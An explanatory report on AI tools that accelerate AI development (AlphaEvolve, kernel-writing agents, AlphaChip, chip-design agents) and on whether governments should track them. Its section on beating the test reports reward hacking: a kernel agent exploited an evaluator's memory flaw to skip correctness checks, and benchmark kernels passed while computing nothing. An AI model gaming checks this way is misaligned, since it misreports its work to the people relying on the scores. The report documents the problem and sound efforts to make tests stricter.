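# AI tools that speed up AI training and chip design: dual-use concerns and the case for government tracking

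## How AI is used to build AI

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their existing AI systems for much of the work of building new ones. These systems write and repair code, run experiments, find faster ways to do the arithmetic AI depends on, and help engineers lay out the chips that perform it. A *self-accelerating tool* is an AI tool whose output makes AI systems faster, cheaper or easier to build, so it can help build its own successors. Whether governments should track such tools is a fairly new question in AI policy, and much of the disagreement depends on a few technical ideas.

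### The ingredients of AI progress

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple calculations joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, or *weight*. Developers set the weights by *training* the network rather than writing out rules for it to follow. Their software runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers first train a general model on a very large body of text and other data (pre-training) and then refine it for particular kinds of work (post-training). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, spent on data, specialised staff and computing.

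A new AI system outperforms its predecessor because the developer used more computing power, usually with more data, or better software. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, draws this distinction in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It uses "software" broadly to include the design of the network, the training method, the techniques for getting good data, and the programs added to a finished model that let it, for example, use a web browser or work alongside other models.

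*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work people do in AI research roughly by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and put together datasets. The two jobs overlap a good deal. The paper, which reports on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, acknowledges that there is little data on what AI research consists of, which makes it hard to tell what share of it AI now does.

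### Chips, hours and waste

*Compute* is the computing work used to train, test or run AI, though the word can also mean the hardware. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A developer has to divide its compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer.

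An *AI accelerator* is a chip designed to do great numbers of AI calculations in parallel. A general-purpose processor can do almost anything, but only a few steps at a time. The best-known accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers originally designed for manipulating images (*The Computer System Trail*, 2026). Google's TPU is another. These chips age quickly, and *AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that its baseline chip, Nvidia's H100, is already approaching the end of its life after years as the standard chip for training.

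How much compute does a training run use? Guidelines under the European Union's AI Act give a formula, which *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies to its own training:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

*N* is the number of chips, *L* is the time they run in seconds, *H* is the peak number of operations each chip can do per second, and *U* is the average utilisation, the share of that peak the chips actually deliver. For example, 10,000 accelerators roughly in the class of an H100 might each have a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running them for 100 days at 50% utilisation would take 10,000 × 8,640,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

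Outsiders tend to forget the utilisation term in the official compute formula, and it varies a lot. For the smaller Thomson model, utilisation was about 85% during continued pre-training but only about 35% in the first stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and gets rewards for good ones. The 35% was an average of widely varying values. The developers used the same percentages as estimates for the larger model. A compute figure can therefore follow the formula exactly and still depend partly on guesswork.

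Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data or for each other, or because the program they are running is badly arranged. A *kernel* is a small program that runs one basic operation on an accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). Training consists largely of such multiplications, so a kernel that keeps more of the chip busy raises *U* and gives the developer more useful operations from the same hardware. Getting the same result with fewer multiplications also helps, but it reduces the number of operations needed and doesn't change *U*.

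Engineers use *chip design software*, also called electronic design automation (EDA), much earlier, to lay out a chip's circuits, simulate them and find faults before a factory makes anything. A better design can raise *H*. It can also make the chip cheaper, so the same budget buys a larger *N*.

### Getting more from the same compute

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a developer gets from a given number of operations. If a new training method reaches the old model's test scores with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Researchers combine it with physical compute in a single quantity:

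effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains the idea with much the same case. If each year's innovations halve the compute that a fixed level of performance requires, then effective compute doubles every year, even if nobody buys a single chip. (For image recognition, the measured doubling time was about nine months, with a wide margin of error.)

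Return to the developer with 10,000 accelerators and set its algorithmic efficiency at 1. It can double its chips, or it can double its efficiency, or it can find kernels that lift utilisation from 50% to 60%:

| | Chips | Utilisation | Physical compute (10²⁵ operations) | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute (10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 50% | 4.3 | 1 | 4.3 |
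| Twice the chips | 20,000 | 50% | 8.6 | 1 | 8.6 |
| Twice the efficiency | 10,000 | 50% | 4.3 | 2 | 8.6 |
| Better kernels | 10,000 | 60% | 5.2 | 1 | 5.2 |

Doubling the chips and doubling the efficiency produce the same result in the last column, but at different costs. Extra chips need buildings and electricity, while extra efficiency needs an idea. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a developer can use a better training algorithm immediately in its next run.

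Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* uses a figure of about three times per year. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed published estimates for pre-training, which ranged from 1.1 to 300 times per year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of around 10 times per year when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Much of the gain may come from better data, so the term "algorithmic" may be slightly misleading.

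The table doesn't show that an innovation can improve efficiency far more on a large training run than on a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to an early version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the paper's level for 2023, that switch alone would make training 352 times more efficient. On a run about a million times smaller, all the algorithmic progress in the study might amount to only a twentyfold gain. The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from much smaller experiments, so it is somewhat uncertain, but the general point seems sound. Ten thousand extra chips add the same computing power for any developer, but the gain from a better algorithm depends on who is using it and what they are training.

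### A better component, automated research, and recursive self-improvement

Improving one component with an AI tool, automating AI research, and recursive self-improvement differ in how much of the work AI does and what is left for people, though public discussion often conflates them.

A component tool produces a better version of one part. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has written faster kernels for training Google's own models. People chose which kernels to improve and how to measure success, and engineers can time each new kernel against the old version. A tool like this can work very well without being able to plan a research project or judge whether one was worth doing.

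The *automation of AI research* is any use of AI to carry out parts of AI research and development (R&D), from writing code to choosing experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from using AI as a source of hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. According to the November 2026 *Technical primer* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision) now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI also proposes and tests its own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The AI company Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits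 of Recursive Self-Improvement*. This does not mean that Claude did 80% of the research, since code is only one of the things researchers produce.

Definitions of this kind are broad enough to include the component tools. In CSET's definition, Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D, and they expressly include designing and manufacturing better hardware, so far as this improves AI. An AI system that helps lay out a chip therefore counts, even if a chip company runs it and no AI developer is involved. Forethought's analysis, by contrast, deliberately holds hardware fixed to examine how far software progress alone could go. Two people can therefore disagree about how automated AI research is just because only one of them counts chip design.

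*Recursive self-improvement* is the end point, at which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human involvement. AISI uses the term for full automation. No real example exists yet. In a hypothetical one from Forethought, an AI system works out the research questions, designs the experiments, and builds and tests a better system, which then does the same. Some recent evidence suggests that AI systems still lack much of what this requires. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test was an early version and covered only one technique.

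Companies do not always use "recursive self-improvement" in its strict sense. OpenAI's researchers often run several coding agents at once, while people set priorities and assess the results, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The article describes recursive self-improvement as AI *helping* to develop more advanced AI. By that definition, it has already begun, and the term covers nearly everything in this field. Salvaggio objects instead that it is unclear what the "self" refers to, because in practice an automated signal replaces human judgement in one task after another.

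I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described the idea of AI building better AI in 1965, long before such tools existed. He argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

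Good assumed a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. Today's tools outperform people only at some things, and people disagree about whether this partial help can reinforce itself in a similar way. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see the early stages of Good's loop in how researchers now use AI. Others think it is more like the arrival of modern programming languages, or the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

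### Two concerns and a policy question

One concern is that if AI speeds up AI research, capabilities with both beneficial and harmful uses could arrive sooner, including those needed for cyberattacks or the misuse of biology. AISI worries that they might arrive faster than anyone can measure them, assess the risks and test safeguards. People discussing AI often describe earlier arrival as shorter "timelines", meaning the expected wait until some capability exists.

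The other concern is who benefits. Developers often use new models internally before they release them. Toner and colleagues expect that if research accelerates, the gap between what a company has and what the public can see may widen, and so may the imbalance of power between the leading companies and everybody else. Chan and colleagues add that with fewer human researchers involved, decisions about AI development could rest with fewer people inside the companies.

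Outsiders have a limited view of how AI is used to build AI. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues wrote that the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Some companies have since offered more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. The policy question is whether governments should require such information or leave disclosure to the companies. If governments do require it, they would also need to decide whether to track particular tools, the compute behind them, or how automated AI research as a whole has become.

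## Tools that speed up training and data centres

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is probably the best-documented self-accelerating tool. It uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to search for better programs, and Google has used some of the results in its data centres and in training Gemini itself. Many newer tools work in much the same way.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

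A user supplies a program that already does the job, however poorly, and a second program, the *evaluator*, that scores it. Markers in the first program show which parts AlphaEvolve may change. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The system picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts and puts it in a prompt, along with other attempts and their scores.
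2. A Gemini model reads the prompt and proposes changes to the code, usually as a list of passages to replace.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and returns one or more scores.
4. The changed program goes into the database with its scores, and may become a parent in a later round.

During the search, progress accumulates in the database while Gemini itself stays the same. One improved method for multiplying matrices took 15 successive changes. When the researchers gave the model the same starting program every time, it did significantly worse on both mathematical problems in the comparison. The database keeps a variety of programs rather than just the top scorers, because a search that refines only its best program so far can get stuck.

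FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, worked on 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of proposals from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals. Its results also improve when it uses a better language model.

### The need for a cheap and reliable score

Language models write a lot of plausible code that is wrong or slow. AlphaEvolve can still work because its evaluator filters out this code, but the evaluator has to run on every candidate. If a search needs 5,000 candidates and each takes one minute to evaluate, a single machine finishes in three and a half days. At 100 hours each, which Novikov and colleagues consider feasible, the same machine would need 57 years, so the user must spread the work over many machines. AlphaEvolve avoids some of this work by giving each candidate small, easy tests first and dropping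 the ones that fail.

The score must also measure what the user actually wants. A survey of the field by Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, gives a general formula for these tasks, which in simplified form is:

$$\min_{a} J(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Feasible}(a) = \text{true}$$

Here *a* is a candidate program, *J* is the quantity to minimise (such as running time or energy), and *Feasible* is true if the candidate meets every requirement for correctness, security and service. The goal is to find the program with the lowest *J* that still works. No tool can measure *Feasible* directly, and often it can't measure *J* directly either. It relies on a finite set of tests or a simulator, and a candidate can do well on these and still fail in use.

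Scoring the options accurately can matter more than searching them cleverly. Shen and colleagues describe Primus, an agent that looks for good ways to divide a training job among chips. Replacing a rough formula with a scoring model calibrated on real measurements raised the projected throughput of its choices by 36%. With the rough formula, an exhaustive search of 530 configurations gained 8.6%, compared with 2.3% for the language model.

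Novikov and colleagues name the method's need for automatic scoring as a limitation, because it rules out tasks that require manual experiments.

### Results inside Google

Google's scheduler, Borg, decides which machine runs each job. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if half its processors are idle, and engineers describe that idle capacity as stranded. AlphaEvolve's task was to write a function that rates every available machine for a given job, after which Borg picks the machine with the highest rating. The function it found fits on a few lines:

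score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

*c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal and grow quickly when they differ. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 10 processors and 40 gigabytes free, so both shares are 0.2 and the score is −2.4. Machine B has 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, so the shares are 0.5 and 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The job goes to A, which still has a useful mix of free processors and memory afterwards. Placing it on B would leave 72 gigabytes of memory free but only 2 processors.

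AlphaEvolve tested its candidate functions in a simulator that Google had built from past workloads. Engineers then checked the best one on recent workloads not used in the search and introduced it across the company. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results and showed that the function recovers otherwise stranded capacity equal to an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The percentage covers all of Google's computing, so it does not measure how much faster AI training became.

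The training result came from a kernel that multiplies large matrices. A chip has to split each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip's memory. Engineers can search for a good size whenever the shape changes, which interrupts research, or write a general rule by hand, which is slow. AlphaEvolve wrote candidate rules and timed them on real TPUs. Google collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users and held back half of them for the final test. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

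These two percentages are consistent if the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time, as Shen and colleagues calculate. Running 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of the kernel's time, and 19% of 5% is roughly 1%. The search also replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments, according to Novikov and colleagues, although Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineering time as weeks.

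The largest speed-up in the announcement, up to 32.5%, is for a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, the operation that lets a transformer relate each part of a text to the others. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimised and that engineers don't normally modify. The model was already trained and running on GPUs, so the speed-up makes AI cheaper to serve but doesn't directly help training.

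Google set up the scheduling and tiling tasks so that a bad candidate could waste time but couldn't produce a wrong result. The scheduling function only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, and the tiling rule splits the multiplication differently without changing the mathematics. The FlashAttention task lacked this protection, so AlphaEvolve compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input.

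### From internal tool to product

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure. In two days it had found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, a job that had taken people months. It had reduced the extra writing to storage that Spanner, a Google database, does for each request by 20%. It had also suggested compiler changes that cut the storage that software needs by nearly 9%. But these are mostly gains in general computing. The update gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it is hard to tell whether the earlier 1% saving was the first of many or one of the easier ones to find.

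Google now also sells the tool. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview in December 2025, and Google's cloud business opened the tool to all customers in July 2026. A customer needs a starting program and an evaluator (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). The evaluator can run on the customer's own machines, which receive candidate programs from Google and send back scores.

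Some customers have used it on AI training. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 candidates. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, made its molecular models train and run about four times as fast. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used it to write GPU kernels for Frontier, one of the world's largest supercomputers.

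The gap between Klarna's doubling and Google's 1% gain is probably due in part to their starting points. Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's training heavily, and AlphaEvolve was improving one kernel. Klarna described "deep architectural rewrites" of a whole training pipeline. Neither customer's figure comes with enough detail about the old system to show how much an experienced engineer could have gained.

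### Kernels written by AI

Kernels suit this kind of search well. They are short, their output can be checked against an existing program's, and their speed can be measured quickly. They are also hard to write by hand because the programmer must know the chip in detail. Much of the work is reducing data movement by choosing tile sizes, keeping intermediate results in the chip's fastest memory, and *fusing* several operations into one kernel so that those results never leave the chip. Some of it is scheduling operations so that one part of the chip doesn't sit idle waiting for another.

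The usual test is KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. A language model writes a kernel to replace the PyTorch code. The test program runs both on the same inputs, checks that the outputs agree within a small tolerance, and times them. Its main score, fast*ₚ*, is the share of tasks on which the new kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the reference. So fast₁ is the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and faster than the reference.

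Getting a model to write a correct kernel is much easier than getting it to write a fast one. In one comparison that Shen and colleagues collected, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel at the first attempt on 43.7% of tasks but beat the reference kernel's speed on only 14.8%. Extra training on kernels raised those figures to 77.0% and 21.8%. Most of the gain in speed came from building the specially trained model into an agent that could test and revise its work. The agent reached 97.4% and 72.9%, with an average speed-up of 2.12 times.

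One of the best results of 2026 came from the chip company Nvidia, where Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, gave an agent more freedom than AlphaEvolve gives its language model. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, decided when to read the chip's documentation, which old versions to revisit and when to run a test. A kernel that gave wrong answers scored zero, however fast it was. The agent worked on a kernel for attention for seven days without human help, exploring more than 500 directions and saving 40 successive versions. On Nvidia's B200 chip, the final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than the one in the company's own cuDNN library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, both of which experts had spent months tuning. The agent then adapted the kernel to a related form of attention in another 30 minutes.

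Attention is among the most heavily optimised code in AI, so even a gain of up to 3.5% over the expert versions is impressive. In one of the two main settings, however, the new kernel was not measurably faster than its rivals on shorter texts. The main tests also covered only the forward pass, in which a model processes its input. Training also needs a backward pass, to work out how to adjust the weights. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found speed-ups harder to get in the backward pass.

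Other 2026 tests show weaker results. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compared AI-written kernels with PyTorch running in TF32, a number format that lets Nvidia chips multiply faster at slightly lower precision, and added hidden tests of correctness. No model beat PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from an average speed-up of 1.43 times under the old rules to 0.88 times, a slowdown. Also, 28% of the best model's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch.

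This is consistent with Nvidia's result, because a benchmark average includes slow kernels that a developer would discard. A developer can also use a week of computing on the one kernel that matters most. So although the average is a reasonable guide to how good a model is at writing kernels, it is a poor guide to how much a determined company can gain from the model.

The bigger constraint is how much of a model's running time the new kernels can affect. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, first tested a leading model on simple operations. It wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of the 56 problems and achieved verified speed-ups on 22, with a median of 1.235 times. They then profiled seven real workloads. Transformers spent 80–86% of their time in matrix multiplication and attention, where they already ran expert-written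 library code. Faster kernels for the remainder would speed up the whole workload by about 1%, and by less as models grow. The outlook was better for recommendation systems, where AI-written kernels could affect 58.2% of the running time.

Nvidia's agent worked on attention itself, so that limit doesn't apply to it, but its gain over the best existing code was small. If attention took a fifth of a model's running time, an attention kernel that was 3.5% faster would save about 0.7% of the total.

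### When a program beats the test instead of the problem

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. A Twitter user then examined some of them and found that they were bogus, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). The agent had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases let its kernels skip the correctness check. Sakana AI apologised, tightened its tests and said it would revise its paper and results, according to a statement quoted in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

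Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means that a system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The system doesn't have to intend to cheat. A search that keeps whatever scores highest will keep a kernel that exploits a bug, and such a kernel often scores very highly because skipping the computation saves time. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel that computes nothing can pass the test. The memory where its output should go still holds the correct answer from an earlier calculation, and the test program reads that answer as the kernel's output.

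Lange and colleagues, most of them at Sakana AI, later measured how much such flaws had inflated results on KernelBench. Their newer system appeared to make kernels 3.13 times as fast on average, but only 1.49 times as fast once they excluded the tasks with known flaws. Some of the fake speed-ups had reached 50 to 120 times. They built a stricter test that varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures running time in several ways.

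Agarwal and colleagues found in September 2026 that an all-zero output would still pass the standard check on 4 of 60 simple KernelBench tasks. One kernel in their own results had a measured speed-up of 283 times but had written only 0.3% of its output. A speed-up that large is itself a warning, but a fake speed-up of 1.3 times would be much easier to miss.

Benchmarks can also miss unintentional errors. Many test each kernel on inputs of one fixed size, so a kernel that fails only on other sizes will pass. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted typical errors in nine kernels and compared their outputs with a high-precision reference on varied inputs. This method caught all nine and passed all 15 correct kernels. Because Sarkar planted the errors, the experiment doesn't show how often language models make them, but it suggests that better tests are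 practical.

### Simulators, clusters and production

Shen and colleagues divide AI infrastructure into seven stages: designing accelerators, developing kernels, compiling models into programs that chips can run, deploying and serving models, operating the cluster, supplying data, and managing power. Language models are now used in all seven, though most research concerns the first three.

For tools that decide how AI jobs use a cluster, the survey separates results by where researchers measured them. The largest improvements come from simulators and other offline tests. In one test, an algorithm for balancing work between parts of a model ran in 3.7 milliseconds instead of 19.6. On real clusters, most improvements were by a factor of 1.02 to 1.79. The only result from production was AlphaEvolve's 0.7% gain.

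The survey offers only weak evidence that simulators exaggerate gains. The simulator for one scheduling tool, SchedMate, matched its physical cluster to within 3.7%. The methods also had different baselines, and beating a simple routing rule by a factor of two is easier than beating a configuration that experts have tuned. The systems differed in size too, and 0.7% of Google's computing capacity may well be worth more than a large speed-up on four GPUs.

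Small gains can also be cheap to find. An agent called OptiCo raised training throughput by 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model, for $0.26 in language-model fees. Its developers estimate that this would save about 1,280 GPU-hours over a training run on a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The fee excludes the cost of building the evaluator, which is often the difficult part.

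Most of these methods work within a single stage. Even AlphaEvolve, which has improved kernels, a scheduler and a TPU circuit, treated each as a separate task with its own evaluator. Researchers have connected two of the stages by testing AI-written kernels inside the software that serves models. Shen and colleagues found no study of the link between accelerator design and kernel development, where one AI tool would design a chip and another would write the programs to run on it.

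## Tools that design chips

A company can start using a faster kernel as soon as it passes its tests, but a better chip design has to be manufactured first, and a bug that isn't caught before then can cost tens of millions of dollars. Companies now use AI tools in most stages of chip design, but there is much less evidence about the tools' effects on AI accelerators than about their effects on kernels.

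### From specification to data centre

Getting a leading-edge chip ready for manufacture usually costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). The report comes from Verkor, a company that builds AI agents for chip design.

Engineers begin with a *specification*, which sets out what the chip must do, how fast it must run, and how much power and area it may use. AI agents can now draft a detailed specification from a short description, though people still choose the goals.

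Engineers then describe the circuits in a hardware language such as Verilog, at the *register-transfer level* (RTL). Registers are small stores of data that update on each tick of the chip's clock, and RTL code defines what goes into each one. The code looks like ordinary software, but all its parts run at once. Language models can write it, although they sometimes treat it as a list of instructions that run in order. Verkor's agent once wrongly reasoned that cutting the number of dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster.

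*Verification* is the search for bugs before manufacture. Engineers simulate the circuit and compare its behaviour with a trusted reference. Verification often takes more than half of total spending, because nobody can patch a finished chip like software. Agents now write many of the tests and trace failures to their causes.

The next step is physical design. Software converts the RTL into logic gates (synthesis), chooses a position for each gate (placement) and connects them with wires (routing). Distance matters because a signal must travel from one register to the next within a single clock tick, which lasts about two-thirds of a nanosecond at 1.5 GHz. If some signals arrive late, engineers must rearrange the layout, change the RTL or accept a slower clock. Google has used AI for placement since 2020, and newer agents read the timing reports and rewrite the RTL themselves.

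Engineers send the finished layout to the factory, a step called *tape-out*. The factory prints the circuits onto silicon using a set of patterned masks. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the price of one set at more than $30 million for a 2-nanometre process, among the most advanced now available. AI also has a small role in the printing stage. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the semiconductor company Substrate had used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of the printing process run several times as fast.

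After manufacture, another plant packages the processor together with its memory. Engineers then test the chips, mount them in servers and install them in a data centre. The design tools in this section don't shorten any of these steps.

### AlphaChip and its critics

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known AI tool for chip design, and researchers have argued for years about how good it is. It handles *macro placement*, which means positioning the large blocks of a chip, such as memory arrays, before other software fits the small gates around them.

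AlphaChip treats placement as a game for one player. It divides the chip into a grid and puts down one block per turn. Once all the blocks are in place, another program positions clusters of small gates and calculates a cost. In the version that critics later tested, the formula was:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how crowded the components are, and congestion measures how crowded the wires are. The reward is the negative of this cost, so a layout with a cost of 0.8 earns −0.8 and beats one that earns −1.2. A neural network plays the game many times and gradually learns to favour moves that lead to higher rewards. It needs a lot of practice, a weakness that *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) also points out. The score arrives only after the last block is placed, so in a design with 133 blocks, the network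 gets little information about which moves were good.

Google researchers first described their reinforcement learning method for chip layout in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In 2021, they reported in *Nature* that it took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human engineers on power, performance and area. They also reported better results than *simulated annealing*, which makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. Early in the search, simulated annealing also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck.

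Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, disputed nearly all of this in *The False Dawn* (2023). He argued that the *Nature* paper withheld most of the inputs and some critical steps needed to reproduce its results. Drawing on two separate evaluations, he concluded that the method did worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. A later version of his paper, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, appeared in a computing journal in November 2024.

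AlphaChip's developers replied the same month in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They pointed out that Markov had co-written one of the two evaluations without saying so, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The other evaluation came from Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego. Goldie and colleagues said the group skipped pre-training, in which the network practises on other chip blocks before it sees the test. They also said it used 26 parallel processes to collect experience where Google had used 512, stopped training too early, and tested on older manufacturing processes. *Nature* had already investigated the AlphaChip paper and published an addendum in September 2024 without retracting it.

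Kahng's group then ran the tests again with these objections in mind. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have since revised, used the pre-trained network that Google had released, 256 collection processes, twice the suggested training and additional 7-nanometre designs. They compared the methods on three processor designs, each in three manufacturing technologies:

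- Simulated annealing reached the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and AlphaChip in the other three.
- Pre-trained AlphaChip had less total signal delay beyond the deadline than annealing in six of the nine.
- A commercial tool from Cadence needed the least wire in eight of the nine.
- On the two larger designs, human experts did better than pre-trained AlphaChip on the final chip measurements in five of six cases.

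AlphaChip also needed a lot of computing time. For one of the larger designs, it used the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than three for the commercial tool.

The mixed timing results arose partly because the proxy cost predicted the quality of the finished chip poorly. On a four-core processor at 7 nanometres, the human layout had a worse proxy cost than AlphaChip's (1.186 against 0.908), but it used less wire (6.5 metres against 8.9) and had only a quarter of the total lateness. A better search for layouts with low proxy costs would not have corrected this mismatch.

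Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the layouts in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, and say that the TPU team took a long time to trust them. They also describe a blind internal comparison in 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing that comparison in full. Google released code in 2022 after checking that this complied with export controls, but Cheng and colleagues found that neither the code nor the data was fully available as of November 2025. Google also didn't provide benchmark results that Communications of the ACM requested.

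Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in it, including Kahng, who was senior author on a rival placement method. But the public tests are now fairly thorough, and they don't support the claim that AlphaChip is generally better than good older methods. It may still be better on Google's own blocks, where Google has far more relevant designs to train on, but outsiders can't check that.

### AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit

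Google has used AlphaEvolve, whose search for faster kernels also cut Gemini's training time, on a TPU design at the RTL stage. It gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the matrix multiplication unit, aiming to reduce area and power without changing what the circuit computes. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits.

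According to the original 2025 AlphaEvolve paper, any proposed circuit change had to pass checks that the circuit still worked correctly, and TPU designers validated this one. The paper also acknowledges that ordinary synthesis software independently found the same saving at a later stage. The finished chip might therefore have been much the same without AlphaEvolve, although engineers generally prefer to make changes early.

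Google now describes the work in stronger terms. In the May 2026 update from Novikov and colleagues, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean called a circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon of the next TPUs. It is unclear whether this was the same circuit, and the update gives no figure for area, power or speed. According to the update, AlphaEvolve has also become a regular tool for optimising TPU designs, which probably matters more than any one circuit.

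### Agents that carry out the whole design

AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve each improved part of a chip that people were designing. Since late 2025, researchers have also given agents whole designs to complete. In one earlier attempt, *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) generated a processor from examples of inputs and outputs in under five hours, and the processor ran the Linux operating system about as well as an Intel chip from the early 1990s. The newer agents are built on language models and use ordinary chip design software much as an engineer would.

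Verkor's Design Conductor received a 219-word description of a small processor based on RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor executes. In 12 hours it wrote the RTL, built the tests and produced several complete layouts. The best ran at 1.48 GHz, slightly below the 1.6 GHz target. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to that of a low-end Intel laptop chip from about 2011.

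Much of the agent's success came from comparing its circuit with Spike, a standard RISC-V simulator. In one test, the third value written to a register was wrong. The agent traced the error to an instruction that the processor had fetched just after a jump and should have discarded, then fixed the fault. The agent also needed precise requirements. Without an explicit limit on the average number of clock ticks per instruction, it sometimes produced a significantly slower processor.

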